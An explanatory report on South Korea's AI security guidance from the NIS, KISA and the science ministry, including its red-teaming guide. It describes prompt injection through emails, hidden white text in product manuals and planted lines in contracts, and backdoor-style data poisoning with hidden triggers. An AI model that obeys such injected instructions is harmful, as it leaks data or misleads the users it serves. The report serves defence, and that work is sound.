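# South Korea's AI security guidance from KISA and the Ministry of Science and ICT

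## Who issues AI security guidance in South Korea, and the intelligence service's 2023 guidelines

In South Korea, the Ministry of Science and ICT and the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), a public body under the ministry, issue AI security guidance mainly for companies and ordinary users. The National Intelligence Service (NIS), the country's spy agency, issues guidance for government departments and other public bodies. The NIS published first, releasing guidelines in June 2023 on the safe use of ChatGPT and similar tools. The ministry and KISA issued an AI Security Guide in December 2025 and added a threat response manual and a red-teaming guide in July 2026. By September 2026, KISA was revising the AI Security Guide to cover AI agents, which use other software to carry out tasks with little human supervision.

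### Basic concepts

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or sound after learning patterns from a very large set of examples. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, is the best-known case. It runs on a large language model, which takes in text (the prompt) and computes a likely continuation.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives everything as text. Suppose a company builds an assistant that reads incoming email and drafts replies. The company's instructions, the user's request and the email all reach the model in one stream. An attacker sends an email that tells the assistant to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. The model cannot reliably tell that this line is content to summarise and not an instruction. If the assistant can send mail, it may forward those messages, even though the attacker has no password and the mail server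 has no flaw.

Data poisoning happens earlier, during training, when an attacker slips altered examples into the data. A spam filter trained on spam that an attacker has mislabelled as harmless will let similar messages through. A subtler version ties the bad behaviour to a trigger, such as a rare phrase, so that the model passes ordinary tests and misbehaves only when the trigger appears. Users can do very little about this, so whoever collects the data and trains the model has to fix it.

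People use "AI security" for at least two activities, and often mix in a third concern that is not about security at all:

- **Securing an AI system** means protecting the model, its data and the software around it from attackers. Prompt injection and data poisoning belong here.
- **Using AI for defence** means putting AI to work on ordinary cybersecurity. The law firm Hwawoo, in a 2023 newsletter, divided this work into threat detection, malware analysis, and vulnerability analysis with simulated hacking. One of its examples is a bank's fraud detection system, which spots an unusual transaction and blocks it or asks the customer for more identification.
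- **Making outputs reliable or ethical** concerns failures that need no attacker. A chatbot that invents a court ruling has failed even if nobody tampered with it.

The ministry and KISA's guidance is about securing AI systems. The 2023 National Intelligence Service (NIS) guidelines cover that and other topics, so they are harder to compare with the later documents than their titles suggest.

### The division of labour between KISA and the NIS

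Article 52 of the Network Act requires the government to establish KISA as a corporation. The Act's English text is the *Act on Promotion of Information and Communications Network Utilization and Information Protection*, from 법제처 (the Ministry of Government Legislation). The July 2024 version, which has since been amended, gives KISA 23 lines of work, including public education and training, support for the information security industry, security certification, and the management and analysis of computer security incidents. None of the 23 mentions AI, but the last lets ministers entrust KISA with other business, so KISA has ample room to write about AI without a specific mandate.

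The same Act divides the work between the ministry and KISA. Article 48-2 makes the minister responsible for collecting information about incidents, issuing warnings and taking emergency measures, and allows the minister to delegate all or part of this work to KISA. Under Article 48-3, an online service provider that suffers an incident must report it immediately to the minister or KISA. Only the minister can use coercive powers, which include ordering a company to preserve its access records, demanding data from it and, after a serious incident, sending investigators to its premises. KISA provides the technical staff and analysis.

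Article 47-4 of the Network Act allows the government to write guidelines for protecting users' information and recommend that users follow them. The provision does not mention AI, and the AI documents may not be based on it. But it means that Korean law provided for security guidelines as recommendations well before any were written about chatbots.

The usual summary, that KISA looks after companies and the NIS looks after the state, is accurate, although no single article sets out this division. *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide by lawyers at the Korean firm Lee & Ko (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2026), says the ministry directs cybersecurity policy across the private sector, while KISA receives, analyses and responds to private-sector incidents around the clock. For the public sector, it cites the Cybersecurity Regulations, a presidential decree that governs the NIS's cybersecurity work and covers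 state agencies, public institutions, schools and government-funded research institutes.

It is not a clean division, though. KISA also supports vulnerability assessments of critical infrastructure, as Ko and colleagues note, and does some of the work of the Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator. In June 2026 the NIS, the ministry and KISA jointly published a roadmap for software supply chain security, according to *국정원 추진 9대 사이버보안 정책...AI방어팀 세계 첫 구축* (방, 2026), a ZDNet Korea report on the NIS's current policies.

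The two systems overlap most awkwardly in cloud computing. A company that wants to sell cloud services to public bodies currently needs both a security certificate from the ministry's scheme and a separate verification by the NIS. 방 reports that the NIS verification alone will be enough from the second half of 2027. An AI company that sells to both a retailer and a city hall therefore has reason to read KISA's guidance for the retailer and the NIS's rules for the city hall.

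### The 2023 NIS guidelines

The NIS began work on its guidelines with outside experts in April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's release. Shortly before publication, Jung reported in *Korea's spy agency to release security guidelines on ChatGPT* that the agency wanted public bodies to benefit from the technology with minimal complications. The two main worries were leaks of personal or work-related information and convincing fake news. Some governments had by then banned ChatGPT, and Italy had imposed a ban over privacy and later lifted it. The NIS chose to regulate use instead of forbidding it. It wrote the guidelines for government departments and agencies and said it would keep them up to date.

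The document lists seven kinds of threat:

- **Wrong information.** A model may be biased, out of date or simply making things up, and an official may then base a decision on its answer.
- **Abuse of AI models.** Criminals can have a model write phishing emails, malicious code or fake news.
- **Imitation services.** Fake apps and lookalike web addresses pose as a popular chatbot to catch its users.
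- **Data leaks.** A model can reproduce material from its training data, and the conversations that users type in can escape.
- **Plug-in flaws.** A plug-in connects the chatbot to another service, and a weak service gives attackers a way in.
- **Browser extension flaws.** An extension that promises to improve the chatbot may install malicious software or collect personal data.
- **API flaws.** An API is the channel through which other programs call the model. Attackers can steal the keys that give access to it, or inject prompts.

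The last entry correctly traces prompt injection to the unclear boundary between data and commands, a fairly early diagnosis for a government document. But prompt injection shares a heading about programming interfaces with another problem, and data poisoning has no heading of its own. Most of the space goes to dangers that staff might face in their daily work. This follows from the readership, since in mid-2023 the typical public body used someone else's chatbot and had no model to defend.

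The first rule for staff forbids entering sensitive information, which includes both non-public information and personal data. For example, an official may not paste an unreleased policy draft into a public chatbot to get help with its wording. Staff must also check the chatbot's output for accuracy, ethics and suitability before using it, make sure that plug-ins and extensions are safe before using them, and keep their login accounts secure. Another rule bans deliberately feeding a model false information for it to learn from. This is the closest the rules come to addressing data poisoning, and they treat it as misconduct by the user rather than an attack the institution has to detect.

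The ban on entering sensitive information is the most useful of these rules, because it works whatever the provider does with the data and takes no technical knowledge to follow. But it is also blunt, because much of the information public bodies handle is neither secret nor published, and a ban that covers all of it rules out a large share of the tasks staff would want a chatbot for.

The guidelines therefore also cover institutions that build their own systems on generative AI. This advice is about planning an IT project rather than personal conduct. The institution has to decide how to connect to or host the model, and build in security measures from the start. This part of the guidelines is the closest to what KISA later wrote for companies, but it is written for buyers. A firm that trains models would find little in it about protecting the training process.

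### What the NIS has done since

In November 2023 the NIS signed international guidelines led by the British and American cybersecurity agencies. The Korean edition, NCSC and CISA's *안전한 AI 시스템 개발을 위한 지침* (2024), names partner agencies from Australia, Canada, France, Germany and many other countries. *안전한 AI 시스템 개발을 위한 지침 (Guidelines for secure AI system development)*, a summary on the Korean forum for users of the AI programming toolkit PyTorch, lists South Korea among the participants and gives the four parts of the text: secure design, secure development, secure deployment, and secure operation and maintenance. These parts follow the life of an AI system from the first plan onward. They cover the developer's side of AI security, which the NIS's own guidelines had treated only lightly five months earlier.

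The NIS later examined DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that became popular around the world in January 2025, and published its findings on 9 February. According to Asia Business Daily's *NIS*, the main findings were that DeepSeek recorded keyboard input patterns that can identify a person, used everything that users typed as training data, and shared user information with advertisers without restriction. Kim (2025), in *South Korean intel agency warns against DeepSeek privacy risks*, adds that the company kept the data on servers in China indefinitely. These findings concern the provider's own conduct, so better defenses against hackers would not have resolved them.

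In the same month the NIS set up a dedicated National AI Security Centre (국가인공지능안보센터). Soon afterwards, on 28 March 2025, the presidential office brought together officials from seven agencies to discuss threats from AI, according to the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *「National AI Security Consultative Group」 Launched* (2025). In August the NIS briefed about 800 information security officials from public institutions on using AI safely, according to MLex's *South Korea's spy agency convenes AI security officials from public institutions* (2025).

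The work became more hands-on in 2026. In the first half of the year the NIS studied how some 290 public bodies had adopted AI and how they managed its security. It then picked 17 of the bodies that had asked for an inspection and began red-teaming their AI systems, which means attacking them in order to find weaknesses before someone else does. 방 reports these figures from a conference that the NIS held in Seoul in September 2026, where it also set out its plans:

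- In December 2026 it will distribute a red-teaming guideline, so that institutions can run such tests themselves, and an "AI security playbook" with mandatory security measures for the AI systems of public bodies.
- In 2027 it will open a test environment for red-teaming to public bodies and ethical hackers.
- In 2028 it will have a system for checking the supply chain of AI systems, meaning the outside components that go into them.

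The NIS also plans to extend its safety evaluations, which have so far focused on language models, to AI agents, but it gave no date. Unlike a plain chatbot, which can only produce a bad answer, an agent that follows an injected prompt can delete files or send messages, so evaluating only the model's text would miss much of the danger. The agency will also post its assessments of open-source models on the system public bodies already use to share threat information.

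The playbook is the most important item here because it would make the advice mandatory. The NIS can press public bodies to comply because it grades their cybersecurity. *국정원, 국가·공공기관 사이버보안 평가 강화* (방, 2026) reports that the agency is making these evaluations stricter. Public bodies will need security staff equal to at least 10% of their IT staff and a security budget of at least 15% of their IT budget. In 2027, the evaluations will extend to more public institutions and the regional education offices.

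The NIS is also addressing a problem left open by the 2023 ban on sensitive input. Its new framework for government networks, N2SF, sorts data into classified, sensitive and open, and sets protection by class. 박 (2026), in *[긴급 공공 보안진단]〈하〉AI 활용 넓히고 보안은 강화…N2SF 전환 속도내야*, argues that public bodies need this change because they have to use AI and cloud services, and uniform blocking hinders this. Institutions have drawn the classes differently, however. 박 (2026), in *국정원, N2SF 데이터 분류 가이드라인 연내 마련…공공 AI·클라우드 활성화 기대*, reported in May that the NIS was therefore drafting common criteria, modelled partly on an American standard, for completion by the end of 2026. With clear classes, a public body could decide which documents may go into an AI service instead of keeping out everything unpublished.

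### KISA's DeepSeek paper and the AI Basic Act

DeepSeek also led KISA to the subject. KISA's March 2025 paper on the Chinese model distinguishes AI risk from AI security and analyses the threats involved. The distinction is helpful here because public debate ran together the provider's data collection, the model's answers and its resistance to attack, which need different remedies. Data collection calls for privacy law or a ban, the answers for better training, and attacks for technical defences. The paper carries a notice that it does not represent KISA's official view, so it is early thinking inside the agency rather than guidance. The AI Security Guide followed nine months later.

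The AI Basic Act, a general law on AI administered by the Ministry of Science and ICT, has been in force since 22 January 2026. It promotes the Korean AI industry and places some duties on companies that develop AI or offer services based on it. Companies must tell users when a service relies on generative AI. They must also manage risks and provide human oversight where AI affects people's lives, safety or basic rights, for instance in health care or hiring. Developers of models trained with computing power above a set threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life and have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents.

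The Act requires some security work from developers of the very largest models, because they could hardly meet that last duty while ignoring attackers. It sets no general set of technical measures against prompt injection or data poisoning, and it gives an ordinary company no guidance on defending a customer service chatbot.

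## The AI Security Guide of December 2025

The ministry published the AI Security Guide (AI 보안 안내서) on 10 December 2025, six weeks before the AI Basic Act took effect. Its stated reason was that existing guidance dealt largely with whether AI outputs were reliable and ethical, and lacked detailed standards for preventing and responding to outside attacks, according to MLex's summary of the announcement, *South Korea publishes AI security guidance, focusing on cyberthreats* (2025).

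A shop's chatbot can pass every check for insults and made-up refund terms even if the shop has no plan for a customer who uploads a fake receipt containing instructions to the model.

### How much of a gap there was

The ministry's complaint is fair for most companies but too broad for banks. By April 2023, two months before the NIS guidelines came out, the financial sector had the Financial Security Institute's *금융분야 AI 보안 가이드라인* (2023). Its chapter on securing training data and models starts with how a firm collects data and prepares it for training. *South Korea*, the law firm Morrison Foerster's list of the country's AI rules, mentions that the sector's security guideline includes methods against contaminated data, leaks of personal information and attacks on models, plus a security checklist for chatbots. So a Korean bank that trained its own model had advice on data poisoning more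 than two years before the ministry's guide.

Other advice was available. The international guidelines that the NIS signed in November 2023 covered secure development in any sector. The privacy regulator's August 2025 guidelines on generative AI covered security wherever personal information was involved. The Asia Business Daily's *SK Shielders "AI Can Be Hacked Too"* describes a guide that the Korean security company SK Shieldus published at the start of 2025 on finding vulnerabilities in applications built on large language models. But the ministry responsible for private-sector cybersecurity had not issued a general AI security standard for companies such as manufacturers and online shops.

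### Preparation and readership

The ministry prepared the guide by analysing Korean and foreign cases and collecting comments from agencies and industry. Morrison Foerster adds that experts from companies, universities and research institutes took part. Both sources describe the cases as relating to AI security policies, so the ministry seems mostly to have compared what other governments and organisations ask for, rather than studied how real attacks unfolded.

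The guide is meant for AI model developers, AI service providers, and users. The 2023 NIS guidelines largely left out the first group, the people who train models. MLex does not list specific threats or measures for any of the three groups.

Korean documents do not all sort companies into the same categories, which can make it hard for a company to tell which advice applies to it. The privacy regulator's guidelines, as Ko and colleagues describe them, distinguish "model developers" from "model users" and divide the items for each into mandatory requirements and voluntary responsibilities. A company that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model would presumably be a model user under that scheme and a service provider under the ministry's.

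### An example: a customer-service chatbot

Suppose an online shop rents a language model from a developer to answer customers' questions, and connects the model to its returns policy, its suppliers' product manuals and its order records. *AIのセキュリティ確保のための技術的対策に係るガイドライン* (2026), a guideline from Japan's communications ministry on technical measures for securing AI, divides security work in a way that fits this case well. The allocation below draws on that guideline and on Korean sources other than the AI Security Guide. It illustrates the kind of standard South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT said was missing, and the guide's own allocation may differ.

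When a customer asks about a broken kettle, a search program finds the passages in the shop's documents that look most relevant and pastes them into the prompt, together with the shop's standing instructions and the customer's question. The model answers from this prompt, and the documents do not become part of the model. Anyone who can change one of those documents can therefore add text to the prompt without opening the chat window.

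**The developer** controls the training data and the training. For language models, the appendix to the Japanese guideline lists only one measure for developers, which is to train the model on safety standards so that it better resists improper instructions. This lowers the share of attacks that succeed but cannot bring it to zero. The developer also has to keep poisoned examples out of the training data. In March 2026, the NIS and agencies from seven countries, including Australia and the United States, issued AI supply chain recommendations that call for data from trusted sources, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NIS and Overseas Cybersecurity Agencies Announce AI Supply Chain Risks*.

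The shop has almost no way of checking any of this. It cannot see the training data, and its own tests would probably miss a hidden trigger. One remedy under discussion is an "AI-BOM", a bill of materials for AI that adapts the component lists that software makers already draw up. In September 2026, the National Assembly Research Service, the South Korean parliament's research body, published a study that proposed putting the AI-BOM into law, as 이 (2026) reports in *공격도 방어도 AI가…"사업자 보안·복원력 의무화해야"*. The list would show the shop where the model and its parts came from, but it would not prove that they were free of tampering.

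**The shop** has the most to do. If it runs the model on its own servers, it should first make sure the model is stored in a safe file format, as the March 2026 recommendations advise. Some formats can also carry program code that runs when somebody loads the model. If the shop only sends requests to the developer's servers, the developer is responsible for handling this risk.

The next defence is in the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. The Japanese guideline includes wording these instructions so that the model resists improper requests. For example, the shop can tell the model to treat everything in a product manual as information and never as a command. This takes almost no effort and helps somewhat, but it is a weak defence on its own because the model receives the instruction and the attack as text in the same stream.

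The guideline also has the provider verify the model's inputs and outputs, and any outside material the model consults. Suppose a supplier's manual contains white text on a white page telling the chatbot to send all warranty claims to a certain web address. A person reading the manual wouldn't see that line, but the search program would pick it up like any other. The shop can scan manuals for hidden text before adding them and block answers that contain links to unfamiliar sites. Filters like these miss some attacks, particularly when the attacker rewords the instruction.

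The order records need a different kind of protection. The shop's ordinary software should use the customer's login to fetch only that customer's orders, whatever the model outputs. Then an attacker who takes complete control of the model's answers still cannot read anyone else's address. It would be a bad design to give the model access to every order and rely on an instruction not to reveal other customers' details. Limiting access is probably the step in this example most worth the shop's money, because it works even when an attacker has manipulated the model.

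It is also where binding law applies. Order records are personal information, and Ko and colleagues note that the security duties in Article 29 of the Personal Information Protection Act cover AI systems that process such information, as they do any other system. The shop has to safeguard the records whether or not it has read the ministry's guide.

**The user** can do the least. A customer can keep passwords and card numbers out of the chat and be suspicious if the chatbot suddenly asks for them. Customers cannot see the system prompt or the manuals, so it would be unreasonable to expect them to notice an injected instruction. The shop's employees are also users, and those who add documents to the collection matter more to its security than any customer does.

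This allocation holds for a chatbot that only answers questions. If the shop lets the chatbot issue refunds or change delivery addresses, it becomes an AI agent. According to the parliamentary study, the main points of attack on agents are their connections to outside tools and the authority people delegate to them.

### Legal force

The guide is advice. Morrison Foerster lists it under "Principles, Studies, & Recommendations", separately from laws and regulations.

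However, *KISA, 자율 AI 에이전트 대상 보안 가이드 2.0 개발* (김, 2026), an article on a Busan news site, states that South Korea has been enforcing the guide since January 2026, and its timeline lists the guide as formally taking effect that month. The article cites no official source for this. The most likely explanation is that it confuses the guide with the AI Basic Act, which came into effect on 22 January 2026, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* confirms. It may instead confuse the guide with the AI safety assurance guidelines that the ministry released the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines*. Those guidelines are a reference for complying with legislation, and their title is close enough to the guide's to cause confusion.

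The law firm Shin & Kim lists administrative fines and corrective orders among the AI Basic Act's sanctions, though the ministry has announced a grace period of at least one year. These sanctions make it important whether the Act separately makes AI security compulsory, and specialists give different impressions. Ko and colleagues write that the mandatory duties of AI operators "heavily intersect with cybersecurity" and include the security of AI systems and the integrity of training data. The parliamentary study found no explicit provision in the Act on cybersecurity or on resilience to adversarial attacks (inputs or data designed to make a model fail), whereas the EU's AI Act has one.

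Both can be right, because a general duty to manage risk plausibly includes the risk of attack, but an official would struggle to find text to cite when penalising a company for failing to scan its documents. The study recommends writing the duties into the Act for operators of high-impact AI, the category for uses that can seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. Its lead researcher, Lee Hae-won of Kangwon National University, doubts that perfect defence is realistic against attacks that use AI. Lee wants companies to restore service before anyone investigates the causes or assigns blame.

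A voluntary document can also become binding in practice if a certifying body or public buyer requires compliance with it. Neither MLex nor Morrison Foerster mentions such a requirement for the AI Security Guide, but both entries are only a few lines long, so the omission is weak evidence that none exists. A private customer could also write the guide into a contract, which would oblige the supplier to that customer to follow it.

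### Compared with the 2023 NIS guidelines

| | 2023 NIS guidelines | AI Security Guide |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Government departments and other public bodies | Model developers, service providers and users |
| What they protect | The institution's information and the quality of its work | AI systems and services, against outside attack |
| Stage of the system's life | Mainly everyday use, with some advice on planning a system | Development, operation and use, to judge by the three readerships |
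| Authority behind them | The NIS, which grades the cybersecurity of public bodies | The ministry, as a recommendation |

The two documents overlap less than their subjects suggest. The central rule of the NIS guidelines is a ban on entering sensitive information, which an official can break without any attack taking place. Training a model on data that an outsider has tampered with is the sort of problem the ministry described, and it can happen to a developer who has never entered sensitive information into a chatbot.

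The NIS guidelines predate the guide by two and a half years, so they cannot cite it. The ministry's announcement, as MLex summarises it, refers to "existing guidance materials" without naming the NIS. If the ministry meant to include the 2023 guidelines, its description only partly fits them, because the guidelines also cover leaks and prompt injection.

A company that sells AI to a public body should start with the NIS's requirements, because its customer has to meet them and will pass them on to suppliers through tenders and contracts. The ministry's guide is still useful during development, but following it does not establish that a city hall may buy the product. The NIS has also added to its 2023 guidelines. According to a brief mention in The Asia Business Daily, it distributed an AI security guidebook in December 2025, the same month as the ministry's guide. Suppliers will have firmer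 rules once the NIS distributes its mandatory playbook.

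## The threat response manual and red-teaming guide of July 2026

On 8 July 2026 the ministry and KISA released a threat response manual (AI 보안 위협 대응 매뉴얼) and a red-teaming guide (AI 보안 레드티밍 가이드), both free to download from their websites. The AI Security Guide, released seven months earlier, was written for three broad groups of readers. The manual is organised by threat and industry, and the red-teaming guide by the steps of a test. A hospital could use the manual to identify the attacks its AI systems face, and the red-teaming guide to test whether its defences hold.

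Digital Policy Alert's *Korea Ministry of Science and ICT and Korea Internet and Security Agency* (2026) dates the red-teaming guide to 7 July. But MLex's *South Korea issues guidelines on AI-related cyber threats, red-teaming practices* (2026), which summarises the ministry's own statement, reports that the guide came out on Wednesday 8 July, Information Security Day in South Korea. The timing was probably deliberate, since the government marked the day by promising to make its rules on preventing and responding to breaches more effective, according to Edaily's *"AI시대 중요성 커진 보안"…정부, 정보보호 실효성 강화 박차* (2026).

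### Why two more documents followed so soon

According to MLex's summary, the ministry gave two reasons: AI threats are hard to assess and address with conventional security frameworks, and red teaming has become more important for finding weaknesses from an attacker's point of view.

The complaint about conventional frameworks is fair. Much ordinary security checking compares software with a list of known flaws, such as a hole in version 4.1 that version 4.2 closes. A language model's weaknesses rarely fit such a list. The model may refuse a hostile instruction nine times and follow it the tenth, and a small change to its standing instructions can bring back a weakness fixed last month. Testers therefore have to attack the model to find out how it responds.

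KISA counted 2,383 security incidents in South Korea in 2025, up from 1,887 in 2024, according to *보안 취약점 신고·조치·공개 제도(CVD/VDP) 도입 로드맵*, a February 2026 roadmap from the government's National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회). The roadmap lists major incidents at the telecom companies SK Telecom and KT and the online retailer Coupang, and adds that the interior ministry acknowledged a hack of the government's administrative network in October. The committee blamed a system that relies on one-off, static checks, and proposed working with friendly hackers to find and report flaws before criminals could use them.

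Those were breaches of ordinary networks and databases, so they provide little evidence of how often anyone attacks AI models in South Korea. But the government had just decided to invite hackers to test its software, which gave it an obvious reason to recommend the same for AI.

### The manual's five classes of threat

The manual sorts threats into five classes: data, model, agent, supply chain and high-performance model (방, 2026, *"AI 보안위협 이렇게 대응하세요"...과기정통부, 매뉴얼 발간*). The definitions and examples below follow common usage in the security field, and the manual's wording may differ.

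- **Data threats** concern the material that a model learns from or consults. Data poisoning belongs here, and so do leaks. For example, a hospital trains a model on patient records, and the model later repeats one patient's diagnosis to another.
- **Model threats** concern the trained model itself. Prompt injection is the best-known case. Another is copying: a competitor sends a model a great many questions and trains an imitation on the answers.
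- **Agent threats** come from an AI system's power to act. An office assistant that needs only the staff calendar may also have access to the payroll system, and anyone who manipulates the assistant then gets both.
- **Supply chain threats** arrive with parts that somebody else made. A company connects its chatbot to a translation tool, the tool changes owners, and the next update starts sending copies of every conversation to the new owner.
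- **High-performance model threats** come from very capable models in an attacker's hands. A criminal group might have such a model search a telecom company's software for flaws that nobody has found yet.

High-performance models differ from the other classes in the manual because the AI is the attacker's tool rather than the system that needs protection. The target may be a twenty-year-old billing server with no AI in it, so even a company that doesn't use AI would still have reason to read this part.

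The classes also overlap. If an outsider slips a false document into a company's files and an agent follows an instruction in it, the incident involves the data, the model and the agent. A company can use the overlap to look for several places where it could have stopped the attack, rather than waste time arguing about which label is correct.

### From diagnosis to response

The manual classifies threats and gives methods for diagnosing and responding to each one. The table illustrates this approach with an example for each class, but does not reproduce the manual's criteria.

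| Class | What to check | A matching response |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Where each dataset came from and who can change it | Restrict who can make changes, and keep a clean copy to return to |
| Model | How often the model obeys hostile instructions in tests | Filter its inputs and outputs, and limit how many questions one user can send |
| Agent | What the agent can read, change or send, compared with what its job requires | Remove the permissions it does not need |
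| Supply chain | Which outside components the system contains and who updates them | Try out updates on a separate copy before installing them |
| High-performance model | How many days the company takes to install an urgent fix | Speed up fixes, and take unneeded systems off the internet |

According to 방, the manual gives senior executives the types of threat with cases of each, and gives security staff and IT operators specific criteria for diagnosis and response. This split is sensible because executives usually decide whether an AI assistant may access the payroll system, and they can do that without knowing how to configure a filter. They do need the results of the diagnosis, though, because they can't learn from other companies' cases which threats are serious in their own.

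### The eight sectors, and a law firm as an example

The manual has threat scenarios for eight sectors: finance, healthcare, public administration, education, manufacturing and energy, telecommunications, law, and IT. The attacks may be similar across sectors, but the damage differs. For example, a chatbot that invents a refund policy costs a shop some money, but the same fault in a system that summarises drug allergies could kill a patient.

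The scenarios are probably not equally useful. Public bodies answer to the NIS, and banks already have their own guidelines. Law firms have much less guidance written for them, so the manual may add more there.

This invented example shows how a scenario for a law firm could run from threat to countermeasure. The firm's client wants to buy a company. The seller gives the firm access to an online folder of 3,000 contracts, and the firm's AI agent reads them all and lists every contract that the other party may cancel if the company is sold. The seller has an interest in keeping that list short.

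Someone on the seller's side could hide text in a few contracts instructing the model to leave them off the list. The client would then pay full price for a company that is about to lose its biggest customer.

**The diagnosis** starts with what the agent reads and what it can do. Everything in the folder comes from a party whose interests conflict with the client's, so the firm should assume that some of it may be hostile. If the agent can also open other clients' files, a manipulated contract could expose their secrets too. To measure the problem, the firm runs 20 old contracts known to contain such a clause through the agent twice, once unchanged and once with a harmless test instruction added. If the agent finds 19 of the clauses in the clean copies but only 11 in the altered ones, the firm knows that its agent is easy to mislead, and it can use the 11 as a baseline for improvement.

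The countermeasures follow from those results. The firm can convert each contract to an image and extract the text from it, so that the model receives only what a human reader would see. This would not remove an instruction in visible small print, so the firm also runs a keyword search for cancellation clauses. Lawyers then read any contract for which the search and the agent give different results. The search is crude and will produce false alarms, but it is a good check on the agent because instructions in a contract cannot change how it works. The firm also limits the agent's access to this one client's folder, then repeats the test with the 20 altered contracts to see whether the number has gone up.

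### Mythos and the high-performance model class

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's Project Glasswing used it to search for flaws so that the software's owners could fix them. In its first report, in May, the project counted more than 16,000 vulnerabilities in the participants' software and open-source software, according to Asia Business Daily.

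This helped organisations that could install fixes quickly but was more dangerous for the others, because a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. A company that takes three months to update its servers is exposed for most of that time to a flaw anyone can read about.

The government responded within weeks. Digital Today's *Government launches public-private response system for hacker-grade AI cyber threats* reports that it analysed 88 disclosed vulnerabilities and on 24 May issued a notice about two that affected South Korea. Thousands more disclosures could follow. The government also asked the chief information security officers of 28,000 companies to strengthen their preparations. It planned a vulnerability management centre at KISA and an emergency system, centred on the presidential National Security Office, for sharing news of flaws and fixes.

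In July the government began building its own AI model for cybersecurity with 256 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, according to Edaily's *정부, ‘사이버 보안 특화 AI’ 개발 착수…GPU 256장 투입* (2026). The leading AI companies train on tens of thousands of such chips, so this model is unlikely to match Mythos. It could still help defend Korean systems, which is the government's aim.

In his opening remarks at a parliamentary audit on 15 October 2026, KISA's president, Lee Sang-joong, said the arrival of Mythos had shown that hacking with AI could become a reality and had also offered a vision of defence with AI. According to 방 (2026), in *KISA 원장 "AI 대전환 맞아 새로운 보안 위협 직면*, KISA had by then set up both the vulnerability centre and a new division for the AI security industry.

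Mythos's influence on the manual is harder to judge. Most likely it led the ministry to add a class for high-performance models to a manual that the ministry would have published anyway. The class was published three months after the Mythos announcement and looks like a response to it. But the ministry's stated reasons for the two documents would have applied just as well in March, and a project that involved wide consultation may have begun before April.

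### The red-teaming guide's four phases

The red-teaming guide is for staff in any industry who want to set up and run an AI security red team. It covers four phases: planning and staffing, preparation, execution, and reporting. The ministry presented both the guide and the manual as advice, saying it hoped companies would find them useful as practical standards, though the Digital Policy Alert database lists the guide under "cybersecurity regulation".

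**Planning and staffing.** The firm decides what to test and why, and puts its permission in writing, because the Network Act forbids entering a network without authority and an unauthorised test can look just like an attack. The team needs someone who understands language models and someone who can test the ordinary software around them. It also needs a lawyer, because an engineer may not know which missed clause would ruin a deal. The guide includes job descriptions for red-team members, which a company can use to recruit or to judge whether an outside firm is offering the right people.

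To prepare, the team builds a copy of the system with invented contracts in it, so that no client's papers are at risk. It also decides in advance what will count as a successful attack, so that it is less tempted to dismiss an awkward result as harmless afterwards.

The team must also choose its targets, which the guide defines across four layers, according to Digital Policy Alert. One common way to divide an AI service is into the model, the application around it, the data and tools it connects to, and the servers underneath, though the guide's layers may differ. Any such list helps prevent the common mistake of testing only through the chat window. In the law firm's case, the dangerous text arrives through the document folder, so a team that made this mistake would never find the problem.

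**Execution.** The team runs its tests and records each input, each output and the model version. It has to repeat the tests because the same input can produce different results. If an attack works 2% of the time, a tester who tries it ten times has an 82% chance of seeing no success (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82) and may report that the system is safe. An attacker who tries a hundred times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. As a rule of thumb, an attack that fails in all of *n* independent attempts probably has a true success rate below 3/*n*. So after 30 failures in a row, the rate could still be close to 10%, and it takes about 300 to bring that limit down to 1%.

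The red-teaming report should describe each weakness well enough for the developers to reproduce it, and explain how much damage it could do. An attack that works 2% of the time is far more serious against an agent that pays invoices than against a chatbot that recommends films. Each weakness also needs an owner and a retest date, so that it gets fixed.

The guide also comes with a checklist and testing tools. In general, a checklist helps a team avoid skipping steps, and automated tools can send far more test inputs than a person could. But such tools mostly repeat known attacks. A company could complete the whole checklist and still miss a weakness specific to its business, so the checklist is better treated as a minimum than as proof that a system is secure.

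### The draft international standard and the consultation

The ministry based the guide on a draft of ISO/IEC 42119-7, the part of an international series of AI testing standards that covers red-teaming. A shared standard makes reports from different red teams easier to compare and lets Korean companies describe their tests in terms that foreign customers know. But a team can follow the standard's procedure and still be bad at finding weaknesses. The ministry may also have to revise the guide if the final standard differs from the draft.

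The ministry consulted AI security staff at private companies, specialist red-teaming firms and academics, according to 방. This was a sensible group to consult for a practical guide. The specialist firms have a commercial interest because they sell the tests the guide describes, but they also have much of the experience. A small company may not need a full red team for a chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours.

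Im Jeong-gyu, who is in charge of the ministry's information security policy, promised to use its AI security red-team programme to develop more attack scenarios and cover more fields, and to update the guide and the testing system as the technology changes. A first sign of this came on 8 October 2026, when ZDNet Korea reported in a headline that KISA had unveiled a red-team testbed covering all areas of AI systems. A testbed lets a team attack a system without endangering a live service. This would help smaller companies most, because they are the least likely to have a spare copy to test on.

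## The planned revision for AI agents, and how industry has responded to the guidance

On 15 September 2026 KISA confirmed to Reuters that it was revising the AI Security Guide to cover AI agents. The new version, Guide 2.0, will have a checklist for companies that deploy agent services. It may also have common controls for physical AI (AI that runs robots, vehicles or factory equipment), according to The News International's *South Korea to develop strict security guidelines for autonomous AI agents* (2026). KISA gave no release date, and no draft seems to have come out by early December.

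According to 김's summary, the Seoul Economic Daily, a business newspaper, listed four controls: limits on what an agent can do and access, records that are hard to tamper with, human approval before high-risk actions, and a way to intervene or stop the agent immediately. KISA's statement to Reuters mentioned none of these, so they may change before publication.

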